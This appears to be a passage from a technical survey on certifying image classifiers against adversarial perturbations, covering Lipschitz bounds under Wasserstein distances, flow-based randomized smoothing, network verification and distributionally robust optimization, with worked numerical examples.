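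At small radii the gains from scale are smaller. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training data, reached 40.7% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, half a point below LipNeXt with two billion parameters and no generated data. On CIFAR-10, with generated data, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.4 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 points at 0.42. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the generated data. Adding images from a diffusion model raised the certified robust accuracy of a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14. Without those images, an even larger network had lower certified robust accuracy because it overfitted the training set.

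The same Euclidean radius also allows a smaller uniform change to an ImageNet image than to a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level out of 255 is a Euclidean change of about 0.22, which lies inside the ball of radius 0.28. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values, so changing each by one level is a Euclidean change of about 1.5, which is larger than both of LipNeXt's ImageNet radii.

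## The case for measuring moved pixel mass, and the Lipschitz bound it needs

The Euclidean distance compares two images pixel by pixel and ignores how far apart the pixels are. Wong and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor guide to which changes are small. If an image slides one pixel to the right, a viewer hardly notices, but nearly every pixel near an edge changes value.

They illustrate the point with a six-pixel image changed in two ways. The first change shifts the picture one pixel to the right. The Wasserstein distance is small because the brightness moves only one pixel, but the ℓ∞ change is as large as it can be. The second change makes every pixel greyer. The ℓ∞ change is small because no pixel changes much, but the Wasserstein distance is large because brightness has to move from the left to the right, halfway across the image.

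For example, suppose a row of six pixels has three white pixels on the left and three black pixels on the right, with the total brightness scaled to 1. Shifting the white block one pixel to the right changes the row by 1.0 in W1 distance, and turning all six pixels the same grey changes it by 1.5. In Euclidean distance, the shift is the larger change, at 0.47 compared with 0.41.

The contrast is mild on six pixels and much sharper on an image of ordinary size. Let a 28 × 28 image show a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background. One change shifts the line one pixel to the right. The other takes a fifth of the line's brightness and spreads it evenly over the whole image, which brightens the background by less than two levels out of 255. With white as 1 and black as 0, the distances are:

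| Change | ℓ1 | Euclidean | ℓ∞ | W1 (total brightness scaled to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the line by one pixel | 56 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spread a fifth of its brightness as faint grey | 10.8 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.4 |

The shift is at least five times larger than the grey in all three norms, but smaller in W1.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, measured the Wasserstein and Euclidean distances between original and shifted images from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Shifting the digits by 5% of the image's width gave an average W1 distance of 1.0, and shifting them by 20% gave 4.2, roughly in proportion to the shift. The Euclidean distance only doubled, from 5.2 to 10.3. Once a shifted stroke no longer overlaps the original, moving it further doesn't change the Euclidean distance.

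Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, make the same case for slight rotations. The Wasserstein ball contains all sufficiently small distortions, while a perturbation model limited to shifts and rotations would leave out every other kind. The ball is also convex, so a blend of two allowed images is itself allowed, which makes it easier to search for attacks.

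The size of the radius limits the argument from natural distortions. Shifting a digit on a black background by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1.0, because all of the brightness moves one pixel. The radius that Wong and colleagues highlight for CIFAR-10 is 0.1, a tenth of that distance. An attacker can also concentrate the movement on a few important pixels, which no shift or rotation would do.

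Hu, Salman and colleagues tested whether training on Wasserstein attacks makes a classifier more robust to natural distortions. It rarely did. The clear exception was blurring on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the mildest blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. They suggest the training protected too small a radius, and a better perturbation model might allow only smooth movements, in which neighbouring pixels move similarly.

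### From moved brightness to a condition on the gradient

A certificate in this model requires a Lipschitz constant in W1. Let f be the predicted class's score minus the score of one rival class. Let ∂_i f be the sensitivity of f to the brightness of pixel i, and let d(i, j) be the ground distance between pixels i and j.

Moving a small amount of brightness t from pixel i to pixel j costs t · d(i, j). Removing it from pixel i changes the score by about −t · ∂_i f, and adding it to pixel j changes the score by about t · ∂_j f. The total change is therefore about t(∂_j f − ∂_i f), and the change per unit of cost is

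(∂_j f − ∂_i f) / d(i, j).

This ratio leads to an exact rule. Among images with the same total brightness, f is L-Lipschitz in W1 exactly when

|∂_j f(x) − ∂_i f(x)| ≤ L · d(i, j) for every image x and all pixels i and j.

The gradient, displayed as an image, can differ between two pixels by at most L times the distance between them.

*Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) interprets the same condition in terms of prices: the difference in a good's price between two places cannot exceed the cost of moving it between them. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the good in the cheaper place and selling it in the other. In the image, brightness is the good and the gradient gives its price at each pixel. An attacker who wants to raise f moves brightness from low-sensitivity pixels to high-sensitivity ones, and L limits the gain per unit of transport.

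### Proof in both directions

Suppose first that f is L-Lipschitz in W1. Take an image x in which pixel i is not black, and move a small amount t from pixel i to pixel j. The new image is at a W1 distance of at most t · d(i, j) from x, so the score changes by at most L · t · d(i, j). Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

|∂_j f(x) − ∂_i f(x)| ≤ L · d(i, j).

If pixel i is black, it has no brightness to move to j, but moving brightness from j to i gives the same inequality. If both pixels are black and the gradient is continuous, the inequality follows from nearby images in which they are not black.

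The other direction requires a theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, derives it from the general theory of transport costs. For two images with the same total brightness,

W1(x, x′) = the maximum of Σ φ_i · (x′_i − x_i),

where φ ranges over all ways of giving each pixel a number such that |φ_j − φ_i| ≤ d(i, j) for every pair.

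Now suppose that the gradient condition holds, and let x and x′ be any two images with the same total brightness. Go from x to x′ in a straight line through the blends x_s = x + s(x′ − x), with s running from 0 to 1. Adding up the small changes in the score along the line gives

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ Σ ∂_i f(x_s) · (x′_i − x_i) ds.

At each point on the line, the gradient divided by L satisfies the constraint on φ. By duality, the sum inside the integral is at most L · W1(x, x′), and so is the integral. Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound on how far the score can fall, which completes the proof.

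The proof uses only the easier half of the duality theorem. For any transport plan Π that turns x into x′,

Σ φ_i · (x′_i − x_i) = Σ Π_ij · (φ_j − φ_i) ≤ Σ Π_ij · d(i, j),

and for the cheapest plan the right-hand side is W1(x, x′). The harder half of the theorem adds that for every pair of images some φ reaches equality. A linear score with that φ as its weights has a W1 constant of 1 and changes by the full distance between the two images.

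For a ReLU network, the condition only needs to hold on each piece where the network is linear. *Analysis on spaces of measures* (2026) contains a counterpart for distributions over continuous space, where the W1 derivative of a function is a Lipschitz function of location.

### Checking only the neighbours

A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but checking adjacent pairs is enough if the ground distance d is the city-block distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical steps between two pixels. A shortest path from pixel i to pixel j has d(i, j) steps, each between adjacent pixels. If the gradient changes by at most L at each step, it changes by at most L · d(i, j) between i and j.

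Checking the 1,512 pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbours is therefore enough. Peyré proves the same for any network where distance is the length of the shortest path, and *Transportation Distance between Probability Measures on the Infinite Regular Tree* (2021) uses the same shortcut.

Wong and colleagues instead measure the ground distance along a straight line, so diagonal neighbours are √2 apart, although the path between them along the grid has two steps. Suppose a gradient rises by 1 with each step to the right and each step down. It differs by 1 between adjacent pixels but by 2 between some diagonal neighbours, so its Lipschitz constant is 2/√2, or about 1.41. For any gradient, the constant is at most √2 times the largest difference between adjacent pixels, because a city-block distance is never more than √2 times the straight-line distance. Checking only adjacent pixels is therefore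 still enough to bound the constant.

The certified radius follows as before, except that L_j is now the largest difference, over all images, between neighbouring entries in the gradient of F_y − F_j.

In the three-pixel example, the score difference is 0.6 and the gradient is (2, −1, 2), so neighbouring entries differ by 3 and the certified W1 radius is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Moving 0.2 of brightness from the first pixel to the second turns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) into (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which is an exact tie, so the radius could not be larger. The Euclidean radius was also 0.2, but the two balls are different, because the tied image is at a Euclidean distance of 0.28 from the original and so lies outside the Euclidean ball.

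### Smooth gradients and short gradients

A Lipschitz bound of L in the Euclidean distance requires that the gradient's length never exceed L. *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (2018) makes the dependence on the distance explicit for image generators trained with a Lipschitz constraint. Many of these generators are trained with a penalty on the Euclidean length of a gradient, which amounts to choosing the Euclidean distance between images.

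The W1 condition limits how abruptly the gradient changes across the image. Adding the same number to every gradient entry does not change the W1 constant, because the total brightness is fixed and the extra terms cancel. A score with a sensitivity of 1,000 at every pixel thus has a W1 constant of zero, although its gradient is very long. Shuffling the gradient's entries leaves its length unchanged but can greatly change the W1 constant.

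Two linear scores on a row of 28 pixels show how far apart the two constants can be. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. The first score's weights alternate between +1 and −1, so their squares add up to 28 and the gradient's length is √28, or about 5.29.

The second has weights that form a ramp, rising in equal steps from left to right and centred on zero. Pixel k has weight a(k − 14.5), so the squared weights add up to 1,827a². Scaling the weights to the same length of √28 gives a = √(28/1,827), or about 0.124, so they run from −1.67 to 1.67.

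Neighbouring weights differ by 2 in the alternating pattern and by 0.124 in the ramp. For an image with total brightness 1 and a score difference of 1, the constants and certified radii are:

| Weights | Euclidean constant | Euclidean radius | W1 constant | W1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 5.29 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ramp | 5.29 | 0.19 | 0.124 | 8.1 |

The two scores are equally robust in the Euclidean distance, but the ramp's W1 radius is 16 times larger. We can check both W1 radii directly. The alternating score is the brightness on odd pixels minus that on even pixels. When it equals 1, all the brightness is on odd pixels, and moving half of it to adjacent pixels produces a tie.

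The ramp's score is 0.124 times the distance, in pixels, of the brightness's average position from the middle of the row. A score of 1 means that the average lies 8.1 pixels to the right of the middle. To produce a tie, an attacker has to move the average back to the middle, which takes as much movement of pixel mass as shifting the whole image by 8.1 pixels.

In both cases, the most efficient Euclidean attack subtracts 1/28 of the weights from the image, if the pixels are bright enough, and the change has a Euclidean size of 0.19. Against the alternating pattern, the attack moves brightness between adjacent pixels, and the W1 distance is 0.5. Against the ramp, it moves brightness from the right half of the row to the left half, and the W1 distance is 8.1.

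A bound on the W1 constant is therefore easier to satisfy for classifiers that respond to the coarse distribution of brightness than for classifiers that must recognize fine texture, because texture consists of differences between nearby pixels.

### Two flaws in the first definition

All of this assumes that the two images have the same total brightness. Wong and colleagues guarantee this by scaling each image to a total of 1, but doing so also removes any difference in total brightness between them.

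Hu, Salman and colleagues broke a classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks by dividing every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. Each dimmed image has the same proportions as the original, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, but the classifier got 86% of the dimmed images wrong. The flaw was more in the definition of the distance than in the earlier attack, which restored the original pixel total after each step.

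Certification would be nearly impossible with a distance that does not depend on total brightness. If f is Lipschitz in such a distance, it must have the same value on x, x/30, x/900 and so on. These images approach pure black, so if f is continuous, its value on x must equal its value on a black image. The same holds for every other image, so f is constant. The only way to avoid this is to rescale every image to a fixed total before it enters the network, which makes f discontinuous at black.

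Duality also shows why we cannot drop the scaling and compare images of different total brightness. If φ has the same value c at every pixel, it satisfies the constraint for any c, and Σ φ_i · (x′_i − x_i) equals c times the difference in total brightness. We can make this product as large as we like by choosing c, so the distance is infinite. Peyré describes a remedy called the flat norm, which also limits φ to values between −1 and 1. This amounts to letting brightness appear or disappear, adding 1 to the distance per unit. An L-Lipschitz score for that distance would need a gradient that is smooth in the W1 sense and has no entry larger than L in absolute value.

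The second flaw concerns the range of pixel values. An attack may push a pixel above 1, the value for white, and attack programs usually fix this by clamping, or resetting the pixel to 1. Clamping doesn't increase the Euclidean distance from the original image, because the original pixel was at most 1. But it also removes brightness, which affects the Wasserstein distance because rescaling the image afterwards raises every unclamped pixel's share of the total.

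For example, a row of ten pixels might have the values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 at positions 1, 2 and 10, and zero elsewhere, for a total of 2.0. Moving 0.4 from position 2 to position 1 moves a fifth of the brightness by one pixel, so the distance is 0.2. Clamping then resets the first pixel from 1.4 to 1.0, which leaves the values 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, with a total of 1.6. The last pixel's share of the brightness has risen from 10% to 12.5%, and the extra share has to come from at least eight pixels away. The distance from the original is now 0.325, which is outside a ball of radius 0.2.

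The attack of Wong and colleagues often used less than half of its allowed distance, so clamping rarely pushed its images outside the ball. Hu, Salman and colleagues built a stronger attack that reaches the edge of the ball. After clamping, its images exceeded the limit by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. An attack that succeeds with an image outside the ball does not contradict a certificate, which covers only images inside it.

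### The corrected definition

Hu, Salman and colleagues define the ball of radius ε around an image x as the set of images x′ that meet three conditions:

- W1(x, x′) ≤ ε, after dividing each image by its total brightness.
- x and x′ have the same total brightness.
- Every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1.

Their attack searches for images that meet the conditions together, so it doesn't need clamping.

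For colour images, brightness can move only within the red, green or blue channel, and the total distance is the sum of the three channels' distances. Each channel's total brightness must therefore stay the same. If only the total across all three channels were fixed, an attacker could dim the red channel and brighten the blue one without increasing the distance.

The gradient condition still gives valid certificates under the corrected definition. If two images have all their pixels in range, so does any blend of them, so the straight line in the proof stays in the set of allowed images. In a colour image, the condition applies only to pairs of pixels within the same channel, so sensitivities in different channels may differ by any amount.

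Wu and colleagues use an equivalent definition for greyscale images that avoids the scaling. They compute the distance between two images with equal totals from their raw pixel values, and limit it to ε times that total. If one computes L from raw pixel values, dividing the margin by L gives a radius in units of raw brightness, and dividing that radius by the image's total gives ε.

This last step makes the radius depend on the background. Shifting the white line in the 28 × 28 image by one pixel moves 28 units of brightness by one pixel, which is all the brightness in the image, so ε is 1.0. Shifting a black line on a white background changes the same pixels by the same amounts and also moves 28 units by one pixel, but that image has a total brightness of 756, so ε is only 0.037. A radius of 0.1 therefore covers a one-pixel shift of the black line but not of the white one.

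## Certifying a classifier against moved pixel mass

When Wong and colleagues proposed the pixel-mass Wasserstein model, they could attack classifiers under it but not certify them. Certification methods of the time started with an interval for each pixel, containing every value the pixel could take within the perturbation ball. They then computed an interval for each unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lower end of the predicted class's interval was above the upper end of every other class's interval, the prediction could not change within the ball.

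The first step fails for the Wasserstein ball because an attacker can empty or fill any single pixel with a small perturbation. Suppose a thin white digit covers 100 pixels of a black image, so each white pixel holds 0.01 of the total brightness. Moving one white pixel's brightness to a black neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. Within a ball of that radius, any one white pixel can turn black, and any one black pixel next to the digit can turn white.

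The attacker can make only one such change, but separate intervals allow all of them at once, so the set of images to certify includes a blank one. At radius 0.1, any pixel within ten steps of the digit can turn white, so the set also includes many other digits. No useful classifier gives all these images the same label. Methods based on duality can work with the Wasserstein ball directly, but they also fail because they use the same intervals to bound the ReLU units.

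### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi found a way around this in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. Instead of listing how much each pixel changes, they list how much brightness crosses each boundary between two adjacent pixels. The list of flows, δ, has one number for each boundary, positive for brightness moving right or down and negative for left or up. A pixel's new value is its old value plus what flows in, minus what flows out:

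x′ = x + Aδ,

where A is a fixed matrix. Its column for the boundary between pixels i and j has −1 in row i, +1 in row j and zeros elsewhere.

Many different flows can turn x into x′. If the ground distance is the city-block distance, the smallest of them has an ℓ1 norm equal to the Wasserstein distance:

W1(x, x′) = the minimum of ‖δ‖₁ over all δ with x′ = x + Aδ.

Levine and Feizi derive this from a 2007 result by Haibin Ling and Kazunori Okada. One half of the proof takes an optimal transport plan and sends each shipment along a shortest path of adjacent pixels. A shipment of size t that travels d steps adds t to the flow across each of d boundaries. This adds t · d in total, which equals the shipment's contribution to W1. Shipments that cross a boundary in opposite directions partly cancel, which can only reduce the total, so the resulting flow has an ℓ1 norm of at most W1.

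The other half repeats the duality argument behind the gradient condition, with flows in place of transport plans. If the numbers φ_i differ by at most 1 between adjacent pixels, then for any flow δ from x to x′,

Σ φ_i · (x′_i − x_i) = Σ δ_ij · (φ_j − φ_i) ≤ ‖δ‖₁,

where the second sum runs over the boundaries. The largest possible value of the left-hand side is W1(x, x′), so ‖δ‖₁ is at least that large.

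In a single row of pixels there is only one possible flow. Whatever the first k pixels lose in total must cross the boundary to their right, so

δ_k = (x₁ + … + x_k) − (x′₁ + … + x′_k).

The three-pixel image (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has running totals 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Moving 0.1 of brightness from the first pixel to the third changes the image to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the running totals to 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The flows between neighboring pixels are 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the W1 distance of 0.2. These flows are also the changes in the running totals, so for a classifier that reads the totals instead of the pixels, a W1 perturbation is an ordinary ℓ1 perturbation of the same size, and any ℓ1 certificate applies.

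In two dimensions, brightness can also circulate. Sending 0.1 clockwise around a block of four pixels gives a flow of ℓ1 norm 0.4 that leaves the image unchanged. Each image therefore corresponds to many lists of flows from a fixed reference image. The certificate still works because it only requires that, for any list for x, some list for x′ is at ℓ1 distance exactly W1(x, x′) from it.

### Noise on the flows

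The smoothed classifier adds independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow, applies the noisy flows to the image, and takes a vote over many noisy copies. The noise preserves total brightness but can make some pixels negative, so the base classifier has to accept such images, and Levine and Feizi train it on them.

The density of this noise at z is proportional to e^(−√2|z|/σ). Shifting one flow by a changes its density by a factor of at most e^(√2|a|/σ). For a whole list of flows the factors multiply, which gives e^(√2‖δ‖₁/σ). If x′ is within a W1 distance ρ of x, then every set of noisy images has nearly the same probability around x′ as around x, up to a factor of e^(√2ρ/σ) either way. For the winning class A and a rival B, this means

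p_A(x′) ≥ e^(−√2ρ/σ) · p_A(x) and p_B(x′) ≤ e^(√2ρ/σ) · p_B(x).

Class A therefore stays ahead as long as p_A(x) > e^(2√2ρ/σ) · p_B(x), or equivalently

ρ < (σ / 2√2) · ln(p_A / p_B).

With σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.016. Dividing it by √2 gives a radius of 0.011 under the straight-line ground distance that Wong and colleagues use.

This is again a Lipschitz certificate. By the inequalities above, ln p_A is (√2/σ)-Lipschitz in W1, just as the probit of the vote share is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance under Gaussian noise. The W1 gradient condition also holds. A score's derivative with respect to a flow is the difference between two neighbouring entries of its gradient, so a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ1 norm of the flows limits the largest of these differences. The noise imposes that limit on ln p_A for any base classifier.

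The same inequality supports a larger radius than the published one. The usual practice replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, the combined share of all the other classes. That share can grow by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ), and A cannot lose while it stays below one half. So the prediction holds for

ρ < (σ / √2) · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

For p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, this gives a certified radius of 0.028 instead of 0.016. The published condition is more conservative because it allows p_A to shrink by the full factor even when the other classes have almost no probability for that factor to multiply.

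### What the noise certifies

Levine and Feizi tested the method with the network designs of Wong and colleagues. They used 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 10,000 to bound its share of the vote with 95% confidence. For comparison, they added Laplace noise directly to the pixels and converted the resulting ℓ1 certificate to W1. Moving an amount t of brightness to another pixel changes the image by 2t in ℓ1 and by at least t in W1, so an ℓ1 radius of r guarantees a W1 radius of at least r/2.

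Their main measure is the median certified radius, the largest radius at which certified robust accuracy is still at least 50%. All radii below use the straight-line ground distance. On MNIST they found:

| Noise σ | Accuracy, noise on flows | Median certified radius, noise on flows | Accuracy, noise on pixels | Median certified radius, noise on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
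| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median radius is 0.0132 with noise on the flows and 0.0062 with noise on the pixels. An average MNIST digit has about as much brightness as 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 corresponds to moving the contents of slightly more than one white pixel by one step.

The number of sampled copies limits the radius in the first row. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9997, which gives a radius of 0.0101 at σ = 0.005. The median radius equals this maximum, so at least half of the images reached it, and more copies would have raised it. At σ = 0.01, the same votes would give a median of about 0.023 with the larger radius derived above.

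For the same votes, noise on the flows gives a radius only √2 times as large as noise on the pixels. The rest of the advantage comes from the base classifier, which is more accurate on images with flow noise. At σ = 0.01, it labelled 95.0% of individual noisy images correctly with noise on the flows, against 89.3% with noise on the pixels.

Levine and Feizi explain this with a square patch of k × k pixels whose total brightness matters for the classification, perhaps because it shows whether the patch contains part of a digit. Noise on the pixels adds k² independent terms to that total, so its variance is k²σ². Noise on the flows affects the total only where brightness crosses the patch's edge, because flows inside the patch cancel. There are 4k flows across the edge, so the variance is 4kσ². For a 14 × 14 patch, a quarter of an MNIST image, the variances are 196σ² and 56σ².

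The comparison reverses for patches smaller than 4 × 4, where noise on the flows adds more variance than noise on the pixels. An interior pixel has four boundaries, so flow noise gives it a variance of 4σ², compared with σ² from pixel noise. The method preserves coarse shapes and blurs fine texture, which suits the W1 gradient condition because that condition allows scores that change slowly across the image.

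On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223, at an accuracy of 77.6%. That is about 60 times smaller than on MNIST, but most of the difference comes from dividing by total brightness. A typical CIFAR-10 image has about 1,450 units of brightness across its three colour channels, where one unit is a single colour value at its maximum. The certificate therefore covers moving about 0.3 units by one pixel, about a quarter of the 1.3 units on MNIST.

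### The hundredfold gap

The smoothed MNIST classifier withstood the attack of Wong and colleagues up to a median radius about a hundred times larger than the certified one. Some of that gap is due to looseness in the certificate, but much of it is probably due to the weakness of the attack.

Wu and colleagues traced the weakness to the step that pulls a candidate image back into the Wasserstein ball. The original attack approximates this step and pulls the image too far in. In one test with a ball of radius 0.5, its output was 0.27 from the centre. Wu and colleagues compute the step exactly. On an ordinary MNIST network at radius 0.2, their attack reduced accuracy to 13.3%, compared with 91.2% for the original. Hu, Salman and colleagues found a similar difference with their own attack, which needed an average radius of 0.135 to fool an ordinary MNIST network, compared with 0.443 for the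 original.

If smoothed classifiers are equally vulnerable to the better attacks, the gap on MNIST is closer to thirtyfold. The change could be greater on CIFAR-10, where the exact attack left an ordinary network with 30.3% accuracy at radius 0.001, less than five times the best median certified radius. These results are for networks without smoothing, so they do not measure the gap directly.

In Levine and Feizi's tests, the network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks withstood large perturbations better than the smoothed network. The new attacks also changed that comparison. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the adversarially trained network kept 95.0% accuracy under the original attack but only 1.1% under the exact one. The smoothing certificates are small, but they do not depend on the attack used.

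### Verifying the network itself

Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use the flows to analyse the network directly. Their method relies on the fact that applying a flow to a reference image R is itself a linear operation, R + Aδ, which they merge with the network's first layer:

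1. Choose a reference image R, and find a flow that turns R into the image to certify.
2. Replace the first layer's weights W with WA, and its offset b with WR + b. The new network reads flows and gives the same scores as the old one gave for the corresponding images.
3. Run any existing ℓ1 verifier on the new network. A certified ℓ1 radius around the flow is also a certified W1 radius around the image.

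In the new weight matrix WA, the column for the boundary between pixels i and j is column j of W minus column i. Over a ball of radius ε, a unit's output before the activation can therefore change by at most ε times the largest difference between its weights on neighbouring pixels. Intervals become useful again because they now start at the first layer's units instead of at the pixels.

For the thin digit and ε = 0.01, a unit with weights between −1 and 1 can change by at most 0.02. If each pixel had its own separate interval, all 100 white pixels could empty and, say, 100 black neighbours could fill, so the same unit could change by as much as 2.

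The ℓ1 ball of flows also contains flows that give some pixels negative brightness, so a verifier that includes them checks more perturbations than it needs to. Removing these flows leaves a polytope, which some verifiers can handle. In Wegel and colleagues' example with a linear classifier, this removal increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. An exact verifier for such polytopes would give the exact W1 radius.

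Wegel and colleagues ran their experiments with FROWN, a faster but inexact verifier, on a three-layer network and 100 MNIST images. The certified radii were about four times those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy (around 98%). They do not claim that their approach is better in general, because FROWN's bounds get much worse as networks get deeper, while a smoothing certificate does not depend on depth.

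They also tried six reference images. The best one varied from one test image to another, so they kept the largest of the six radii. In principle, the choice of reference image R should make no difference, because the flow turns any R into the same image and the terms in R cancel. The variation therefore probably comes from the verifier's numerical search.

### Heartbeats, and the years since

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) studied one-dimensional recordings of the heart's electrical activity, where a small Wasserstein change shifts part of a heartbeat slightly in time. Their attack fooled the classifier in up to 100% of cases on one dataset with five classes, and in up to 62% and 74% on two datasets with two classes. They then adapted a defence that adds noise to the flows.

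With σ = 0.01, the reported certified accuracy is 100% below a radius of 0.01, then declines and levels off above 0.1. The unsmoothed networks listed for the three main datasets were between 83% and 99.3% accurate, so the 100% figure probably leaves out signals that the classifier got wrong.

They also averaged the scores over only 100 noisy copies and do not mention allowing for sampling error. At 95% confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.012 at that noise level under their condition, even if every copy gives the same result. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence had limited success. When they ran it with σ = 0.1 on signals that had fooled the original networks, it recovered some correct answers for small perturbations and few for larger ones.

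A limited search found no new certificate for moved pixel mass from 2024 to 2026. Recent work on Wasserstein robustness, such as *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), mostly applies the distance to shifts in the data distribution.

### A certificate from one run

A deterministic certificate is also possible by combining a special first layer with the 1-Lipschitz networks developed for the Euclidean norm. This is an original derivation, and no experiments support it yet.

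Let the first layer compute Wx + b, and write w_i for column i of W, which holds the weights from pixel i to every unit. Moving an amount t of brightness from pixel i to its neighbour j changes the layer's output by t(w_j − w_i). Let K be the largest Euclidean distance between the columns of any two adjacent pixels. For the smallest flow δ from x to x′, adding up the changes gives

‖Wx′ − Wx‖ ≤ Σ |δ_ij| · ‖w_j − w_i‖ ≤ K · W1(x, x′).

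So the first layer is K-Lipschitz from W1 to the Euclidean norm. If every later layer is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the whole network has constant K, and the certified radius is

margin / (√2 · K)

for the city-block ground distance, or margin / (2K) for the straight-line one. One ordinary run of the network is enough to compute it. The training methods for wide Euclidean margins apply unchanged, except that the loss must use K as the network's Lipschitz constant.

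A layer that computes running totals along a row of pixels has K = 1 and loses no information. Moving 0.2 from the first pixel to the second in (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) changes the running totals by a Euclidean distance of 0.2, which equals the W1 distance. This layer would suit the heartbeat recordings.

For images, the first layer can be a convolution. The columns of neighbouring pixels are then shifted copies of the same filters, so K measures how much the filters change when shifted by one pixel. Passing the pixels on unchanged gives K = √2. If each unit instead averages a 3 × 3 block, neighbouring pixels share six of their nine units, so their columns differ by 1/9 in six entries and K = √6/9, about 0.27. This constant is about five times smaller, but averaging also shrinks the differences between images that the later layers need for a wide margin.

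de Bie, Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Stochastic Deep Networks*, come closest to this construction. They built networks that take whole distributions as input, such as clouds of points. One of their layers maps each location to a vector and averages the vectors over the distribution. For an image, this is a linear layer whose column for each pixel is the vector for that location. They proved that such layers are Lipschitz in W1 if the map from locations to vectors is Lipschitz. They wanted networks that learn stably from distributions and did not use the bound to certify a classifier's predictions.

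The bound on the first layer is tight when all the moved brightness crosses the boundary with the largest column difference, but it can be loose when the change is spread over many pixels. Suppose the first layer passes the pixels through unchanged, and each of 100 white pixels moves one step into a different empty neighbour. The W1 distance is 1.0, and the bound allows a Euclidean change of 1.41. The actual change is only 0.14, because the bound adds the sizes of the 100 small changes, while the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Overlapping filters reduce this gap because nearby movements in the same direction then affect the same units.

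## The case for a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution

The Euclidean and pixel-mass models certify one prediction at a time, and they let every image change by the same amount. Inputs rarely change that way once a classifier is in use. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lighting and weather, whose effect on an image varies with time and place. An attacker may also alter only the images whose predictions are easy to flip. The distributional Wasserstein model allows for such variation because it limits only the shift of the data distribution as a whole.

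Distributionally robust optimization, an approach from operations research, minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They contrast it with two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimizes the average loss under a distribution assumed to be known, which in practice it seldom is. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set, which can be too cautious because a rare value counts as much as a common one.

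For a classifier with loss ℓ and data distribution P₀, the worst-case loss at budget ρ is

R(ρ) = the maximum of E_P[ℓ] over all distributions P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ,

where E_P is the average under P. A data point here is an image together with its label. The ground distance is usually Euclidean for images with the same label and infinite if the labels differ, so an adversary can alter images but not labels.

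Many other measures of the difference between distributions would not work here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point, and it is infinite if the new distribution contains an image that the old one does not. Brightening every test image by one level would therefore produce an infinite divergence but only a small Wasserstein distance.

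### Limiting the average movement or the largest

The Wasserstein distance of order p, written W_p, is the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)^p, under the cheapest plan for moving the probability. For W1 this is the mean distance moved. Larger values of p give more weight to long movements, and W∞ is simply the longest movement. With 100 equally likely images and a budget of 0.1, an adversary has these options:

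| Distance | What the budget limits | Move all 100 images by | Move ten images by | Move one image by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Mean movement | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| W2 | Root mean square movement | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| W∞ | Largest movement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is equivalent to the Euclidean ball, since each image may move up to 0.1 from where it started. Chu (2026) proves in *Concave Certificates* that the worst-case loss over the W∞ ball is the average of the worst losses in the balls around each image, apart from a technicality at their edges. Certified robust accuracy is therefore already a distributional guarantee, though specifically for W∞.

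Wasserstein distances satisfy W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞ because a mean never exceeds a root mean square, which never exceeds a maximum. The W1 ball of radius ρ therefore contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, so a guarantee over the W1 ball is stronger.

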